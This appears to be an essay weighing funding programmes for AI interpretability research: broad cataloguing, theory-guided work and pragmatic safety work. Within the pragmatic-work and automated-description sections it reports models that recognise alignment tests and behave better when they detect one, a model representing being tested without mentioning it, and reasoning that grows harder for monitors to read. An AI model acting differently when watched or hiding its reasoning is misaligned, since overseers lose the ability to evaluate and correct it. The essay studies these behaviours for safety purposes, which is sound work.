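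When Cammarata and his colleagues first studied the last layer of InceptionV1, they could interpret almost none of its neurons. He now reports that after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in the network's size or training data, at least 99 per cent of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. If he is right, researchers spent years trying to explain what was partly a quirk of one design.

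Theories can go out of date as well, but at least one has already carried over from small models to large ones. Mathematical work on very wide networks showed how to scale the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, so that the best setting for a small model is also close to the best for a large one. Engineers can now tune the small model and reuse the setting on the large one.

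### The units are still unknown

These differences make early theorising more attractive for networks than it was for living things. But interpretability researchers have to guess at their units, just as early ethologists had to guess where one unit of behaviour ended and the next began. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare features to subatomic particles, which nobody can see directly and physicists had to postulate.

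Even the field's most famous polysemantic neuron is in dispute. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Cammarata thinks the neuron, which responds to cats and cars, is detecting a V shape they share. It also reports that Potts considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models.

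A large catalogue built on the wrong units can waste decades. Around 1800 the anatomist Franz Joseph Gall collected hundreds of skulls and casts because he believed that the brain had separate organs for traits such as cunning, and that a well-developed organ raised a bump on the skull. His followers measured heads for much of the nineteenth century. Gall got his units from a theory, so theorising early doesn't protect against this mistake.

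It seems sensible to keep catalogues small until somebody has compared several kinds of unit on the same model. For instance, three teams could describe the same layer, one by its neurons, one by the entries of a dictionary and one by pieces of its weight matrices. Each team would then predict the results of the same hundred interventions.

### Four ways to spend the money

Researchers who agree about all of this could still disagree about what to fund. There are at least four programmes to choose from:

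| Programme | What it would fund next | What would show it failing |
|---|---|---|
| Broad description | Dictionaries and neuron atlases for many more models, with automatic labels | Only the compilers use the entries, and each new model makes them obsolete |
| Short alternation | Small catalogues made to answer a stated question, followed by toy models that explain the oddities | Every round corrects the methods, but no explanation survives a change of method |
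| Theory-guided work | Measurements that a mathematical theory picks out, in networks small enough to retrain | The predictions fail in ordinary training, or the measurements find only what people already knew |
| Pragmatic work | Safety problems in current models, using the simplest method that works | Solutions stop working on new models and nobody can say why |

Broad description has a problem of scale. In 2024 Anthropic trained a dictionary of about 34 million features on one of its models. If an AI system could label a feature for one cent, labelling them all would cost $340,000. But features act together, and the number of pairs is

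34,000,000 × 33,999,999 ÷ 2 ≈ 5.8 × 10¹⁴.

Testing every pair at one cent each would cost $5.8 trillion. At a million tests per second, testing every pair would take about 18 years, and testing every set of three would take about 200 million years.

Cataloguers must therefore choose which pairs to test. Suppose that 300 features are active at each word, and that a researcher tests only the pairs that are active together somewhere in a sample of a million words. Each word supplies 300 × 299 ÷ 2 = 44,850 pairs, so the sample contains at most 45 billion, less than a ten-thousandth of the total. This makes the job manageable, but it relies on a small theory of how networks work, namely that features matter to each other only when both are active. Applied across layers, the same rule would miss a feature that keeps another switched off, as some detectors do in the curve circuit of InceptionV1.

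Alternation avoids this expense because each catalogue only needs to be large enough for one question, as in the work on feature absorption. The danger is that researchers can keep alternating indefinitely. Since 2022 they have moved from neurons to dictionaries, and some have moved on to weights. They may be steadily correcting their approach, or they may be repairing an idea they should have dropped.

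### Letting a theory choose the measurements

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory offers a more principled way to select. It describes how freely a network's weights can change without making its loss (the error that training reduces) much worse. Near a good solution, the volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the best shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ as ε gets smaller, where λ is called the learning coefficient.

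For example, suppose a network has a single weight w. If the loss is w², the weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum lie between −ε^(1/2) and ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, they lie between −ε^(1/4) and ε^(1/4), so λ is 1/4. When ε is 0.0001, the first range is 0.02 wide and the second is 0.2. A solution with a lower λ is simpler in the theory's sense, because more settings of the weights work almost equally well.

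After n training examples, the theory's idealised learner favours the solution with the lowest free energy, which is approximately

F = nL + λ ln n,

where L is the average loss. Suppose that a crude solution has a loss of 0.51 and a λ of 10, while a precise one has a loss of 0.50 and a λ of 50. With 10,000 examples, F is about 5,192 for the crude solution and 5,461 for the precise one, so the learner favours the crude one. With 100,000 examples the figures are 51,115 and 50,576, and the preference reverses. The switch comes at about 43,000 examples. The theory therefore leads researchers to expect sudden changes in what a network has learned, and gives them a quantity to track while they look for these changes.

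Hoogland and his colleagues also measure what they call susceptibilities. They make one piece of text count slightly more and calculate how the loss responds when they vary the weights of a single component. By comparing the responses to many texts, they separated the attention heads in a model's induction circuit from the other heads. This is encouraging, but it shows only that the method can recover a known structure, because researchers already knew about induction heads. Hoogland also acknowledges that the theory describes a Bayesian learner, which considers all possible weights at once, whereas real training follows a single path through them.

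Hoogland's historical argument for theory comes from engineering. In 1817 a steamboat's boiler exploded at Norwich, killing ten people, and the House of Commons set up a committee on steam engine safety. Over the following decades, scientists developed thermodynamics, which explained what the engineers had been dealing with. But the committee had already recommended wrought iron, safety valves and pressure tests. The example supports fixing urgent problems first at least as well as it supports Hoogland's argument.

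### Setting the question of order aside

Nanda, Smith and colleagues propose something close to fixing urgent problems first. They start from a safety problem, look for a task that measures progress on it in today's models, and try the simplest methods before complicated ones. It does not matter to them whether a method counts as description or theory.

In August 2025 Potts wrote that he still had no success story showing that interpretability helps AI safety. A good candidate came the next month. Anthropic had found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0 per cent of the company's existing alignment tests, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Lindsey's team found a direction in the model's activations that represented being tested. When they subtracted it while the model ran, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8 per cent. They had derived this direction from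 a single pair of contrasting prompts, and dictionaries of features did no better, despite the enormous effort researchers had put into them.

Nanda, Smith and colleagues had learned a similar lesson in 2024. They judged their dictionaries mostly by how accurately the dictionaries reconstructed activations, and for months learned little about whether they were useful. They learned more from practical tasks. The dictionaries were good at revealing things nobody had thought to look for, such as features that respond to people and places the model has learned facts about. Researchers who already knew what they wanted to study did better by building a dataset for it. This partly answers the question of order, since it suggests that a catalogue is most useful to people who do not yet have a hypothesis.

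The programme allows exploration driven by curiosity, but Nanda, Smith and colleagues aim to find out within about two weeks whether it is leading anywhere. They make an exception for Lindsey's team, which spent a month or two on the vague question "What is the Assistant?" before finding a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to its usual helpful character. They accept that the project might have failed if the team had needed a measurable task from the start.

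Some of the simple methods may not keep working. The DeepMind team often begins by reading a model's written reasoning. In December 2026 Lindsey reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has likewise found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey concludes that methods that inspect activations are now more urgent, not that his team should return to decomposing whole models.

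### Replies from the ambitious side

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a reply to Nanda, Smith and colleagues, Gao (2025) argues that a solution nobody understands may stop working without warning when models change. He compares such a solution to one found by toggling a program's settings until it happens to run. If future AI systems look very different from present ones, researchers will need knowledge that applies to both.

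Gao also argues that researchers pursuing full understanding can get feedback on their work. In one test, they replace a network's activations with activations simulated from their explanations, then check whether the network still performs well. He reports that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests, so researchers have to use weaker ones. Gao takes this to mean that there is plenty of room for progress. It could equally mean that the goal is out of reach, and researchers can't use zero scores to tell which method is closest to it.

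The weaker tests do show progress. In 2022 researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain how a small model completes one type of sentence. Gao and his colleagues can now explain behaviours of about the same complexity with half a dozen channels and neurons. However, they did this in networks they trained from scratch to have few connections, and they have not yet extended the method to existing models. One commenter on Gao's post objected that AI systems absorb so much of the world's detail that no person could hold a complete explanation of one in mind.

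Another objection came from a commenter named Richard, who replied to Nanda, Smith and colleagues by asking readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict the practical effects of a theory before inventing it, and considering only plans that would work within ten years. This is a fair criticism of choosing every project by its expected use. But it relies on the same biased sample as the argument for cataloguing, because nobody lists the people who followed their curiosity for twenty years and found nothing.

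*The pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) argues that work which has to beat simpler methods survives by winning that comparison, whether or not it produces understanding. This is a danger for research whose value will appear only later. Nanda, Smith and colleagues partly address it by allowing a project to prove itself with a prediction that could turn out false, a condition theorists should be willing to accept.

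### When description becomes cheap

In most of these arguments, description is slow work done by people, but AI systems are taking over much of it. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) presents an agent that chooses which features to study and then refines its explanations of them.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, go further by doing without a fixed list of features. They train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. They judge a description by how closely the rebuilt activation matches the original. Anthropic used this method before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model internally represented that it was being tested but its output did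 not mention this. The training does not directly reward true descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked these findings by other means.

The evidence so far suggests that if descriptions become very easy to produce, the first shortage will be of reliable tests rather than ideas. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) gave agents 84 small circuits whose workings were known from their construction. The agents observed each component, proposed a function for it and designed an intervention to test the proposal. The best scores from any agent were 79 per cent for choosing the right type of function for a component and 83 per cent for identifying what a circuit did. The agents' written accounts of the components were weaker, with a best score of 0.59 out of 1.

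The better agents usually proposed hypotheses that fitted their observations. They failed more often at later stages, when they left gaps in a test, wrote code that did not run, or could not reach a verdict. GPT-5.4 planned the soundest tests, but only 52 per cent of its attempts to run code succeeded, compared with 93 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Tan and colleagues found a similar weakness when they asked ten agents to search Gemma's 131,072 features for the one that best represented a given concept. The best agent's features responded more strongly to the wrong text in about 3.5 per cent of comparisons (a score of 92.91), against about 0.5 per cent for features chosen by experts (98.92). The agents did much worse when judges tested how the features affected the model's answers. Adding an expert's feature to the model's activations raised the relevance of its answers to the concept by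 about 2.3 points on a four-point scale, while adding the best agent's raised it by about 1.3. The agents also often misread their own measurements.

These failures may not last long, because stronger models have appeared since both studies, and Tan and colleagues found that agents with more general ability tended to do better. If agents learn to test their explanations reliably, the next shortage will probably be of theory. A million correct accounts of separate components would not explain why networks develop those components. But agents may learn to produce theories too. Simon and colleagues expect the important advances to come from people working with AI, and want people to be able to follow the theory because someone has to oversee the systems it describes.

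*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) suggests training an AI assistant, instead of relying on human theorists, to predict the results of interventions on another model. The assistant would have to pass its information through a short list of concepts that people can read. If it predicted well but the concepts explained little, interpretability researchers would, like biologists using AlphaFold, have accurate predictions from a network they do not understand.

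### Experiments that could decide between the programmes

Historians cannot rerun Darwin's work without Gould's report to see whether he would still arrive at common descent, but researchers can run a similar experiment with AI agents. They could hide a goal in a model and give hundreds of identical agents the same time and computing power to find it. Some agents would get a catalogue of the model's features, some a theory of how such goals form, some both and some neither. The differences in success between these groups would measure how much each kind of help enabled the discovery.

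Early results conflict on whether interpretability tools help agents. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that current tools for examining a model's internals do not give agents clear gains. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that agents given the team's descriptions of activations did better than agents without them at investigating a deliberately misaligned model. Such comparisons require unfamiliar problems because agents may remember published answers. Khan and colleagues left out a well-known circuit for this reason. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) is about the difficulty of judging such agents.

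Cataloguers could also use the catalogue of one model to predict the next. Before anyone examined the new model, they would write down which features it should contain and what disabling each one would do. Their predictions would have to be better than those of someone who had read the training data but never seen the catalogue, since that person could already predict that a model trained on English text will represent France. Liu, in *What's the difference* (2026), expects some findings from small models to become more pronounced in large ones, and others to fade or change into something else. Broad description is much more worthwhile if most findings persist from one model to the next.

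Theorists should have to predict a feature before anyone finds it, as Darwin did with the moth. Some language models arrange the months of the year in a circle. Twelve items can go round a circle in 11! ÷ 2 = 19,958,400 different orders, ignoring the starting point and direction, so the right one would be very hard to get by luck, but people already know the order of the months. Simon and colleagues cite work that derives such arrangements from the correlations between words in the training data. A theorist could do the calculation for a set of words with no familiar order and publish the predicted arrangement before anyone looks inside the network.

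The pragmatic programme also needs a test. New models come out every few months, and researchers could repeat the procedure that worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5 on each one without adjusting it. If it kept working, Gao's warning about solutions that nobody understands would be somewhat less convincing. If it failed and its designers could not explain why, they would have a good reason to spend more money on finding out how these models work.
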